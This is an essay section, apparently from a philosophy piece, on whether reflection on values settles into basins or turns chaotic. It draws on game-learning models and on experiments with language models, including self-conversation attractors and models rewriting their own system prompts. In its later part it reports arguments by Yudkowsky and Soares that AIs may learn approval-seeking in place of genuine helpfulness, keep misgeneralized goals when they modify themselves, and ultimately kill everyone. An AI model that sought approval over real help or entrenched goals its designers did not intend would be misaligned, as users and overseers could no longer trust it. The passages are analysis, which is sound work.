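Suppose again that a single number x describes someone's view, and that each round of reflection replaces it with a new number. In a contracting process, every difference between people's views shrinks. For example, each round might take people halfway to 0.4, so that x → 0.5x + 0.2. Two people who start at −1 and 1 are then only about 0.002 apart after ten rounds, and everyone approaches 0.4.

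The opening toy example, x → (3x − x³)/2, has two basins, one on each side of zero. Well inside a basin, differences shrink. People who start at 0.50 and 0.51 are about 0.0002 apart after four rounds.

Suppose a person's view is a number x between 0 and 1, and each round of reflection replaces x with 4x(1 − x). This process is chaotic. Two people who start at 0.300000 and 0.300001 are still only 0.0005 apart after ten rounds, which anyone would call agreement. After twenty rounds, one is at 0.94 and the other at 0.03, because the gap roughly doubles in each round and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Both views then keep changing forever, sometimes close together and sometimes far apart. Measuring the starting views a million times more precisely would make only about twenty more rounds predictable.

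The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. If F′(x) is the factor by which one round stretches a tiny gap at x, the exponent is the long-run average of its logarithm:

λ = lim (1/n) × [ln|F′(x₀)| + ln|F′(x₁)| + … + ln|F′(xₙ₋₁)|], as n goes to infinity.

The exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, in the contracting example, and ln 2, or about 0.69, for almost every start in the chaotic one. In the example with two basins, it is negative for every start between −1 and 1 except zero. At zero it is positive, although a person who starts there never moves. So a positive exponent is not enough for chaos, because the process also has to keep moving without repeating itself.

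The chaotic rule has two endpoints, 0 and 0.75, which it leaves unchanged. But almost nobody who starts elsewhere reaches them, and the slightest error would drive away someone who did. An idealizing subjectivist needs an endpoint that reflection would lead to, so proving that one exists would not be enough.

Chaos can also be orderly in the long run. Almost everyone who follows the chaotic rule spends a third of their rounds above 0.75, wherever they started. If Giovanni's reflection were like this, an idealizer could stop looking for a final view and instead use the share of time he would spend holding each view. Giovanni would then have definite idealized values of a kind, and so would people who started differently. But the idealizer would have to explain why the views Giovanni would return to more often should count for more.

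### Chaos in deliberation and learning

Nobody has written down the true equations for reflection on values, but philosophers and physicists have studied some related processes. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats decision-making as a process with feedback. According to the online simulation *Deliberation Dynamics*, a person starts with a probability for each option, compares each option's expected utility with the average under their current probabilities, then shifts probability toward the options that do better.

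They have to repeat this because leaning toward an option can change how good it looks. Suppose Francene wants to avoid crowds and can go to either of two beaches. If she expects other people to reason as she does, each beach will look worse to her the more she leans toward it. She reaches a deliberational equilibrium when further thought no longer changes the probabilities. *Dynamic Deliberation* points out that this may be a firm decision or a stable state of indecision.

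Some processes of this general kind never reach equilibrium. Skyrms (1993), in *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium*, studied a population whose members each follow one of four strategies. Strategies that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer. As Skyrms raised one payoff from 2.4 to 5, the population's behavior changed from settling down to repeating a cycle, then to repeating longer ones, and finally to chaos. In the chaotic case, the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.010 using base-2 logarithms, so a small difference between two starting states would double about every hundred units of time.

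The population needed four strategies for chaos because its mixture changed smoothly. With three, the mixture moves on a flat surface and its path can't cross itself, which rules out chaos. If Giovanni's reflection smoothly shifted weight among three values by a fixed rule, it might cycle, but it couldn't be chaotic.

This protection disappears if people change their views in jumps. Wagner (2013), in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, found chaos in a game with only two strategies and one equilibrium. The game is a little like choosing a beach, since the first option becomes less attractive as more people choose it. Everyone revises at the same time, and a parameter β sets how strongly they respond to differences in payoff. If x is the share of people choosing the first option, each round multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(β(1 − 3x)). The equilibrium is always x = 1/3, but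 people reach it only if they respond gently enough:

| β | Result, starting from x = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | x settles at 1/3 |
| 3.5 | x repeats a cycle of four values |
| 5 | x is chaotic: 0.10, 0.79, 0.004, 0.37, 0.26, 0.51 … |
| 15 | x repeats a cycle of three values |

Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − 2β/3. When β is greater than 3, people overcorrect so much that the error grows. Someone reflecting on their values could overcorrect in the same way. After reading about distant poverty, Giovanni might give nearly all his attention to strangers, then notice how badly he is treating his family and overcorrect towards them.

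Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in simulated games of rock–paper–scissors in which two players repeatedly adjust how often they use each move according to how well it has been doing. The players never approached the best-known solution, which is to choose at random with equal probabilities. When ties were worth nothing to either player, their strategies followed regular paths. When one player gained 0.5 from a tie and the other lost 0.5, some paths became chaotic and others stayed regular. In one set of starting points, the path was chaotic if the first player began by choosing paper 4% of the time, and regular if that figure was 5%.

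This game has no attractors, so its players are not in separate basins. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that no practical measurement of the starting strategies could always tell them apart. Even so, the long-run average payoff on every path is the same as that of the random solution.

Chaos may become normal in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) generated the payoffs of complicated games at random. They found that the range of conditions under which learning settles at a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players increases.

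### How far values resemble strategies

These models show that sensible-looking rules for improvement can produce chaos, but they are models of choosing strategies. Francene's deliberation changes how likely she is to go to each beach but not her dislike of crowds, which reflection on values might change. The players also have opponents who respond to every change they make, whereas an argument about distant poverty doesn't become weaker because Giovanni has started to accept it.

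Sato and colleagues argue that having an opponent explains why chaos can last. If one player's strategy changes in a regular way, the other can predict it and win more often. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated players will therefore either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, since neither leaves anything to exploit. Giovanni has no opponent, so he has no such reason to be unpredictable. If he always changes his mind back after a week, nobody gains from the pattern, and once he notices it, he can use that knowledge to stop.

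The comparison is closer if several parties reflect together. The delegates in a moral parliament respond to one another's bids, and the people in Yudkowsky's proposal influence one another as they grow up together. A person's own drives might also compete for control in something like a game with many players. Even in these cases, the result of Sanders and colleagues may not apply, because they drew payoffs at random. Payoffs are not random among people who share a language, a planet and many basic concerns, or among the drives of a single person.

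### Reasons to expect reflection to settle

The strongest reason to doubt that reflection is chaotic is that it pushes toward coherence. In the scoring model of Beisbart and colleagues, for example, the process of reflection always stops. Freivogel found that similar starting commitments tend to lead to similar endpoints, which is the opposite of what chaos would produce.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) illustrates both the power and the limits of this reason. Jones repeatedly fed language models a weighted average of their own possible next words. Without the layers that do most of the model's processing, each step of the loop lowers a quantity called energy, so the loop can't cycle. With those layers in place, there is no such guarantee, and the loop is chaotic at some settings.

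A person's reflection has this guarantee only if every revision makes them more coherent by some fixed standard. Wanting to be coherent is not enough, because people can overshoot. Jones mentions work on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network in the direction that reduces its errors. In some simple models, even this procedure becomes chaotic when the steps are too large. People may also change their minds about what coherence requires, or invent concepts that create new conflicts.

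Memory should help too, at least if each argument counts only once. Suppose two people start with views that differ by 0.2, and each always holds the equally weighted average of their starting view and every argument they have heard. After both hear the same ninety-nine arguments, their views differ by 0.002.

But some evidence suggests that memory can make a process less stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla claim in the title of a 2024 paper that memory loss can prevent chaos in games (cited in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, 2026). In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five AI agents discuss policy questions for twenty rounds. Repeated runs of the same discussion diverged more slowly when the agents could see only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen,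 on all four questions where the researchers tested this.

This may be because forgetting weakens old commitments, whereas a long transcript lets the agents keep responding to their own earlier responses. Mistakes may help for a similar reason. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) found that occasional errors can make chaotic learning settle into an equilibrium, although learning with errors can also be chaotic. So a good memory should make Giovanni's reflection more stable if he uses it to weigh all the arguments together, but perhaps not if he uses it to keep responding to his own earlier views.

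People can also notice that their views are unstable and change how they reflect. Suppose the people in the chaotic example decide to move only halfway to wherever each round would have taken them. Their rule becomes x → 2.5x − 2x², and everyone who starts strictly between 0 and 1 settles at 0.75. That value was already an endpoint of the original rule, and taking smaller steps lets them reach it without deciding where it is. This is a good argument for reflecting in small steps, as Christiano recommends.

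Other remedies would themselves determine the result. If the two people who started a millionth apart get tired of changing their minds and stop after twenty rounds, they will hold opposite views for the rest of their lives. Those views would be their endpoints only because they stopped at that round.

Being able to change procedure doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) write that real players would probably change how they learn as a game went on, but they also cite earlier work in which more sophisticated learning was chaotic. The rule for changing one's procedure is part of a larger process, which could also be unstable.

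Careful reflection seems more likely to lead to a few basins, with some noise, than to be chaotic. Most of the known examples of chaos depend on opponents or on overcorrection, and an idealized person reflecting alone has no opponent and can learn not to overcorrect. This guess is less secure for large groups and for reflection that keeps raising new questions. It also leaves open how wide the basins are, which Dai later took up in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. The basins might be much wider in some directions than in others. For example, people might recover from somewhat distorted views about cruelty but not from slightly different views about population size.

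### Telling chaos from basins and noise

A process with two basins can look chaotic at first. In the opening toy example, the gap between two people who start at 0.01 and −0.01 grows from 0.02 to 0.50 in eight rounds. The average exponential growth rate is 0.40 per round, more than half the rate in the chaotic example. Someone who stopped measuring there would report a positive Lyapunov exponent, even though the process is about to settle down.

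Shimao and colleagues measure instability similarly, by how fast the average gap between runs grows from round 3 to round 20. They call the result an index of instability and don't claim that it proves chaos.

A better test would use many copies of the same mind:

| Test | Two basins | Chaos | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start two copies in exactly the same state | They stay identical | They stay identical | They separate |
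| Start them slightly apart | They meet, unless a border lies between them | They nearly always separate | They separate |
| Make the starting gap ten times smaller | About a tenth as many pairs separate | Pairs separate slightly later | No difference, once the gap is smaller than the noise |
| Nudge one of them after a long time | It recovers | They separate again | The nudge gets lost in the noise |

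Varying the starting gap is an especially good way to distinguish chaos from a process with two basins. If pairs start at random places between −1 and 1 in the example with two basins, about 0.5% of them will separate when the gap is 0.01, and about 0.05% when it is 0.001. In the chaotic example, nearly all pairs separate at either gap, and the smaller gap delays this by only three or four rounds.

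Jones used an even smaller disturbance: the rounding differences that can arise when a computer processes the same calculation in a different batch. In the smallest model, this changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 loops that had been repeating.

The measurements also have to continue for a long time. In Skyrms's game, one setting produces behavior that looks chaotic for a long while before settling into a cycle. Skyrms remarks that an attractor "lives at t = infinity, but we do not". Jones rechecked a random sample of the settings that had looked chaotic, and only 74% stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

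Exponents are harder to estimate when views change in jumps. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers representing a question inside a language model, then let the model reason step by step. The original and altered runs usually chose the same words for a while, then separated quickly once one chose a different word. A smooth exponential curve therefore fitted the gap between them badly. Jaca and colleagues recommend recording how long two runs take to first differ.

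They also look for patterns that noise would not produce. For example, they mark every pair of moments at which a run is in nearly the same state, and estimate how many dimensions its path fills. They interpret their results as signs of chaos, but a sudden separation could also come from a close decision between two words, much as Giovanni might suddenly change his verdict after his confidence in it had slowly fallen.

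In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged the internal state of an AI agent in a committee as it chose a word. The nudge changed one of the agent's next ten words in 604 of 5,120 trials where its two leading choices were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 trials where one choice was clearly ahead. The researchers followed fifteen of the changed discussions to the end, and three reached a different final decision. They don't claim that the committee is chaotic. If small differences mattered mainly near a border, we would expect sensitivity to appear almost only near ties, as it did here.

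Experiments on people can't measure differences nearly this precisely. If someone rates an action from 1 to 7, the smallest gap a researcher can see is 1 and the largest is 6, so the gap can double fewer than three times. That isn't enough to tell exponential growth from any other kind. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, the effect of false feedback shrank over a week, which counts against chaos in everyday political opinions. But it is little evidence about years of philosophical argument, in which one round might take a month.

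## What tests of language models show

A researcher can ask a language model a question, let it reason for as long as they like, and then start again with a copy that has no memory of the first attempt. Researchers can easily repeat this hundreds of times with small changes, so in one way models are far better subjects than people for studying where reflection leads. But researchers usually see only the model's text, and its wording can change completely while the model's opinions stay the same. The text can also settle into a fixed pattern that expresses no opinion.

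To test reflection directly, an experimenter would start with some values, give the model reasons to revise them, and then check what it favours in cases it hasn't seen. Most existing experiments do only part of this.

### Copies in conversation

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or test report, for its model Claude Opus 4. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other after giving them an instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 sampled conversations, about 96 times on average. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do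 this, and called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The pattern also appeared within fifty turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a particular task or role.

When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, Claude described the conversations as joyous and recommended continuing them. This approval is weak evidence that Claude's reflection leads to bliss, for the reason Carlsmith gave about procedures that ratify themselves. And when copies of Claude could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, before the bliss began.

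The blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which a slight bias toward spiritual subjects grows as each copy builds on what the other has written, without either needing to persuade the other. If every message were 10% more spiritual than the one before, thirty steps would multiply the effect by about 17.

Other models' conversations end differently. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes thirty-turn conversations between copies of several models, started from five different openings. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When asked to talk about climbing, they began normally, then drafted scripts for explaining why gyms grade their routes differently, and finally repeated "Grades are local" back and forth. A liking for building things might count as a starting drive, but the repeated phrase is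 hardly a considered view.

The researcher also tested OLMo, an open model, at several stages of its training. At one stage, all five conversations ended with the copies repeating the same passages word for word. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, four of the five ended in lines such as "Just being. Together."

Later Claude models also differ in what they discuss with copies of themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, covers seven Claude models with 200 conversations each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity (46%), and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%). The companion summary *Section 7* reports that 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular discussion of the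 copies' inability to end them. If good reasoning led Claude to bliss, more capable versions should have reached it too, unless Anthropic had trained them not to.

### Similar words, different views

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model, or two different models, debate a controversial topic for twenty turns, one in favour and one against. They used seven main models and twenty topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, so that they could measure how much the messages differed.

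Each model's debates with itself began in much the same place as other models' debates but ended in a distinct region. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping ran a selection of the debates three times, and each debate ended in a similar region every time. When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku influenced its partners more than they influenced it, partly by drawing them into commenting on the conversation.

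Ko and Geiping also asked the models after every turn how strongly they supported the statement under debate, on a scale from 1 to 5. When models weren't assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. In debates between different models, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral, but Grok stayed strongly supportive. The two sides' messages in Grok's debates became similar even though their stated positions stayed apart, so a researcher who measured only the text would have wrongly concluded that the two sides had converged.

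The questionnaire makes this a better test of opinions than the open-ended conversations were. But the models were playing assigned roles, and nobody checked whether a changed answer would have affected their other judgements.

### Passing a text along

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied drift in text directly. A model received a text, followed an instruction, and passed the result to a fresh copy, which did the same, for fifty steps. The study ran 1,800 of these chains, using six models, three instructions and twenty starting texts, with five repeats of each combination.

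The researchers scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain would bring the score ever closer to I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues treat as the position of an attractor with strength 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.25, every text's score moves toward 0.4, and each chain of fifty steps removes three quarters of the remaining distance. The researchers found such an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property.

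The pull was strongest when the models were told to continue the text, weaker when told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when told to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Looser instructions therefore gave the models' own tendencies more influence. Those tendencies may also distort the results when an experimenter tells a model to reflect on its values however it likes.

The method can find at most one attractor because it fits a straight line. Suppose people in the opening toy example start evenly spread between −1 and +1 and finish at one extreme or the other. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.5, so the method would find no attractor where there are two. In the actual experiment, the positivity scores of two Llama models ended up in two separate clusters, but the method still gives a single position for them.

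None of these tests measures reflection on values. Each copy of the model receives one text and one instruction, with no argument for changing anything, and a story can become more cheerful without any change in values.

A model can also appear to reflect when it is only drifting toward its usual answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares models' first reasoning about a problem with their reasoning after being told to reflect. In all five models, the second attempt moved closer to what the model typically wrote about that problem, whereas people's second attempts moved slightly away from the typical answer. The problems weren't moral ones, but if models reconsider moral questions in the same way, copies of a model with different opinions could all return to its default view, regardless of the arguments they had read.

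### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closest to a direct test by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new version and tried it out in conversation with a copy that was following it. It could then adopt the draft, discard it, or declare that no further change would help. Some runs had no goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and others asked it to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. Stroganov ran each combination three times, usually with a limit of twenty rounds. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the model declared that it had finished:

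| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude models never needed more than ten rounds. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to its 101st version, and it still hadn't finished.

The models that carried on did so in different ways. Grok-4 kept adding worthy aims to a list, and one of its new versions differed from the previous one only by the words "health literacy". In one run, Gemini 3 Pro took on a series of characters, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each criticized its predecessor, and the main ones came back every four or five rounds, in a cycle with no endpoint.

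GPT-4o may have reached a stable point even though it kept rewording its instructions. For twenty of these changes, Stroganov had it answer the same question under the old and new versions, then choose the better answer. In every case its choice depended on which answer came first, so it could not reliably detect any difference the changes made. A model may also declare that it is finished before it reaches a stable point. The Claude models typically stopped because their own tests had revealed no problem, but a harder test or a new argument might have revealed one.

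To compare different runs, Stroganov checked which of a list of values each final version mentioned. The overlap between two versions is the number of values they both mention divided by the number that at least one of them mentions. If each mentions four and they share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The average overlap was 0.59 for two versions by the same model and 0.48 for versions by different models. A model could therefore start from the same blank prompt and finish with noticeably different lists. Random word choices and the different goals probably explain some of that.

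A model may also keep a value that its instructions no longer mention. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its instructions from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The text no longer mentioned helpfulness, but the model's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with the previous, 50-word version.

The experiment had only three runs of each kind, so the exact rates mean little. It measures the values that models write down, not how they act on them. It involves something like reflection, since the models decided what to aim for and had some evidence about the effects. But nobody presented them with a conflict between their values or an argument against any of them.

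### Shared values and shared training

For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs. In the runs without a goal, a search of 134 prompts for words about domination, deception and power-seeking found none. The common values were generally there from the first version, so repeated revision can't have produced them, which weakens them as evidence that reflection converges. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final versions were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's.

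The obvious explanation for the agreement is shared training. The companies train their models on much of the same human writing, then train them further to be honest, clear and helpful assistants. The models may therefore agree without having reasoned their way to the views they share. Agreement would be better evidence about reasoning if the models had started with different values and come to agree only after considering the same arguments.

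Changes in training move the attractors. OLMo's conversations ended differently at different stages of training, and Perez and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions shifted the attractors for length and difficulty. Even if the extra training made the models better reasoners, that wouldn't obviously explain why they came to prefer stories of a different length. Training also makes disagreement between models hard to interpret. If one company has trained its model to sound cautious and another has trained its model to sound bold, the models may reach different conclusions because of that training, not because good reasoning leaves the choice open.

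### Wording and company

Studies of moral judgement are relevant, but they usually measure a single answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's stance from the effects of words and positions. For example, a model that leans toward the word "no" would advise Giovanni against reporting a colleague if he asked whether he should report them, and against keeping quiet if he asked whether he should keep quiet. Such a bias is a reason to distrust one answer, but it doesn't show that longer reflection would have several endpoints, since the model could consider both wordings and notice the contradiction.

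Repeated discussion gives a small difference more time to affect the outcome. Shimao and colleagues gave their committees twelve policy questions on subjects such as immigration, health and free speech. In one set of experiments, all five agents were copies of a small open model, and the researchers removed every source of randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. They then wrote each question in twenty ways with the same meaning, including ten rephrasings and nine versions with only the formatting changed. The discussions diverged and often ended in different recommendations. When the agents judged separately, without discussion, the wording usually mattered less, though not for every question.

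Commercial models gave varying results even when the wording stayed the same. Shimao and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely word, which many users expect to make results almost repeatable. On one health question, the average gap between runs with the same setup grew by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20 when all five agents were the same model and had no special roles. It grew by a factor of about 5 when the agents were different models.

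These are the clearest cases of debates that start almost identically and then diverge, and the choices involve values. But an agent can change its mind about health insurance because it now predicts different costs, while still caring about the same things.

The small nudges by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also show that text and opinion are only loosely connected. All fifteen altered discussions they followed continued in different words, but only four led to a change in any recorded preference or decision.

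Agreement within a group can also mislead. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines groups of three agents answering questions that have correct answers. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, the original majority prevailed in 73–83% of cases. If everyone had copied one member picked at random, the majority would have prevailed 67% of the time. The majority's size alone could therefore explain much of the result, though this doesn't show that the agents ignored the arguments.

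Group discussion can also push moral judgements in a particular direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had six models rate responses to moral dilemmas, either alone or in groups of two or three over six rounds. The groups were more utilitarian, giving more weight to overall welfare and less to moral duties. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the rules of a debate also affect moral judgements. An idealizer who wants to know what a model would value after reflection therefore has to specify whether it reflects alone and, if not, how the discussion works.

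### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had a model work through the same moral arguments in many different orders, reconsider its earlier conclusions, and then apply its values to new cases. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) links reflective equilibrium to methods language models use to improve themselves, but its experiments concern accuracy and truthfulness rather than values.

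A months-long study of people would be hard to run, but a similar experiment with a language model would be easy. Four arguments, perhaps including Greene's, can be presented in only 24 orders, so researchers could test each order fifty times, or 1,200 runs in total. After the model had reread the arguments and reconsidered its conclusions, the researchers would give it moral cases that the arguments had not mentioned, wording each question in several ways.

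Running the test several times with each order would separate the effect of order from chance. If runs with the same order disagreed as much as runs with different orders, the disagreement would not be due to order.

A second group of copies should read unrelated texts of the same length. If they ended up with the same moral views as the first group, the arguments would not explain those views, and the model would probably have drifted back to its default. The researchers could also train some copies to start with different values. If those copies' views converged after they read the arguments but not after they read the unrelated texts, that would be much better evidence of convergence through reasoning than any existing experiment provides. The evidence would still be limited to copies of one model, which had all learned what a good argument looks like from the same writing.

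## Would an AI and a human with similar drives end far apart?

Copies of one model share nearly everything, so experiments on them provide little evidence about how an AI's reflection would compare with a person's. Suppose Francene and an AI both start out curious, reluctant to lie and eager to help people who ask. Both then reflect for as long as they like, and the AI can rewrite itself along the way. They might end up valuing much the same things, or have so little in common that each would consider the other's ideal world a waste.

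Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the second outcome in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main claim is that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online supplement explains in more detail why they expect an AI's reflection to lead it to strange values.

### Drives that only look alike

Training rewards an AI for its behaviour, and different drives can produce the same behaviour. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same data can reward both helping people and getting them to say they were helped. An AI with either drive would do well in training, and the difference would show only when a user was pleased with bad advice. Yudkowsky and Soares think present models have mostly learned to seek approval.

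*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) describes a simple experiment with a similar result. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up one key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Salib, a law professor, suspects that training is path-dependent. An AI that gets its first rewards from pursuing a slightly wrong goal becomes better at pursuing it, and continuing may then be more efficient than starting again.

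Human kindness also has an odd history, according to *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and using their own brains as a model was an easy way to do it. Modeling someone else's pain can stir people's own feelings, so they wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their own toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model, and it can learn that dropped rocks hurt people without anything like a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares think even intelligent aliens might lack general kindness, for example if evolution had given them exact instincts about who shares half their genes and who shares an eighth.

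In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind uses its present preferences to decide how to change, so even a very intelligent AI might not repair such flaws. People know that natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, but very few have responded by devoting their lives to sperm or egg donation. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly what its designers had wanted and have no wish to want the same thing. It would correct its false beliefs about biology, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would find nothing wrong with that desire, because the desire leads to more giant cheesecakes. Carlsmith used the same kind of self-approval to show that a procedure can meet its own standards without being a good one.

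Resolving conflicts between its drives need not lead an AI to the values a human would reach. Someone torn between revenge and reconciliation may choose reconciliation as they grow wiser, but *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* attributes this to the other human motives involved in the decision. An AI might instead face a conflict between a drive that leads it to encourage users' delusions and one that leads it to make things up, and it would settle that conflict with whatever other strange drives it had.

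Their most useful example is curiosity, because the AI and the human could start with the same impulse. Francene likes being curious and would feel diminished without it. An AI with no such fondness might conclude that curiosity is a crude way of estimating how much information is worth, and replace it with a calculation. Suppose each begins with even odds of keeping the impulse. If each round of reflection raises Francene's odds by 5% and lowers the AI's by 5%, then after fifty rounds she has a 92% chance of keeping it and the AI has a 7% chance.

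### Three sources of distance

Yudkowsky and Soares run several things together when they say that reflection makes the problem harder. In terms of the update Vₜ₊₁ = F(Vₜ, aₜ), two minds can end up apart for three reasons:

- They have different starting drives, V₀. Wanting to help and wanting approval are different drives, however similar the behaviour.
- They use different reflection procedures, F. Francene and the AI could be equally curious but treat their curiosity differently when they examine it.
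- They are subject to path effects, such as tie-breaks or the order of arguments. These could separate even two runs of the same person's reflection.

The supplement gives an example of a difference in procedure. In standard decision theory, learning that a shop has run out of orange juice changes whether it is worth going there, but not how much anyone likes orange juice. People don't separate means and ends so neatly. Someone who has driven to the shop a hundred times may grow fond of the route and miss it after moving away. A mind that kept means and ends strictly separate could make the same trips without acquiring any new value.

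Its best example of a path effect involves several adults Yudkowsky and Soares know, who trace their outlook to one thought they had at about age six. These adults doubt that they would have had the same thought two days later, or that it would have mattered as much, if something had prevented it the first time.

With enough runs of each mind, one could measure how much path effects contribute. Let X be the endpoint of a randomly chosen run of Francene's reflection and Y the endpoint of an independent run of the AI's, and let m and n be their averages. If values could be placed on a common scale, the average squared distance between the two endpoints would be

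E|X − Y|² = |m − n|² + Var(X) + Var(Y).

The two variances measure how much each mind's endpoint depends on its path. The first term comes from differences in drives and procedures. Suppose the endpoints of two runs of Francene's reflection have an average squared distance of 8, so that her variance is 4, and the AI's variance is also 4. If the average squared distance between her endpoint and the AI's is 9, then 8 of the 9 comes from path effects, and she has little more reason to worry about the AI than about a second run of her own reflection. If it is 100, path effects still account for only 8.

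To separate drives from procedures, an experimenter would have to give Francene's starting drives to a copy of the AI while keeping the AI's own way of reflecting, and then do the reverse. The two effects might not add up to the total difference, since a difference in procedure may matter only to a mind with certain drives. For example, the AI's lack of fondness for curiosity would make no difference if it had never been curious. Nobody can make Francene reflect twice from the same starting point, and there is no agreed scale for values, so the formula is more useful for sorting arguments than for producing numbers.

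### Why the argument might not spare other humans

Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future shaped by nearly human values could be almost worthless. A mind that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. The usual explanation is that two ways of scoring outcomes may agree well about ordinary outcomes but disagree about the extreme ones a powerful mind would find by searching through everything possible. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong standard may then be no better than a random one by the right standard.

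In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether this reasoning also applies between humans. He returns to the question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), where he writes that the standard arguments for fragility also imply serious divergence between people with slightly different psychologies, and even between one person's earlier and later selves.

Path dependence can't by itself show that AIs are a special danger, because sensitivity to small differences doesn't separate AIs from humans as a group. If reflection greatly enlarges small differences, Francene and Giovanni will end up far apart too, and perhaps so will two runs of Francene's reflection. If it doesn't, an AI whose drives really are similar to Francene's should end up fairly close to her.

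In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they have equal standing before God, played an important part in ending most slavery. They would like to believe that humanity would have reached a similar view some other way, but they aren't confident of it. If they are right to doubt this, Giovanni's concern for distant strangers may depend on an accident of religious history. That would be evidence that human values are path-dependent, and a rerun of human history would be as exposed to such accidents as an AI would be.

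Humans could share an endpoint that a rather similar AI would miss, if the border between two basins separates them from the AI. In the opening toy example, that border is at zero. If all humans start between 0.2 and 0.8 and the AI starts at −0.1, the humans will converge and the AI will go the other way, even though it starts nearer to some humans than those humans do to others.

But this result depends on the border lying in the gap between the AI and the humans. Suppose nobody knows where the border is, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. It then has a 15% chance of separating the AI from all the humans and a 30% chance of dividing the humans from one another. If the AI starts at −0.9 instead, the chance that it alone ends up somewhere different rises to 55%. So the AI is a special case only if it starts far from people, and that has to be shown separately.

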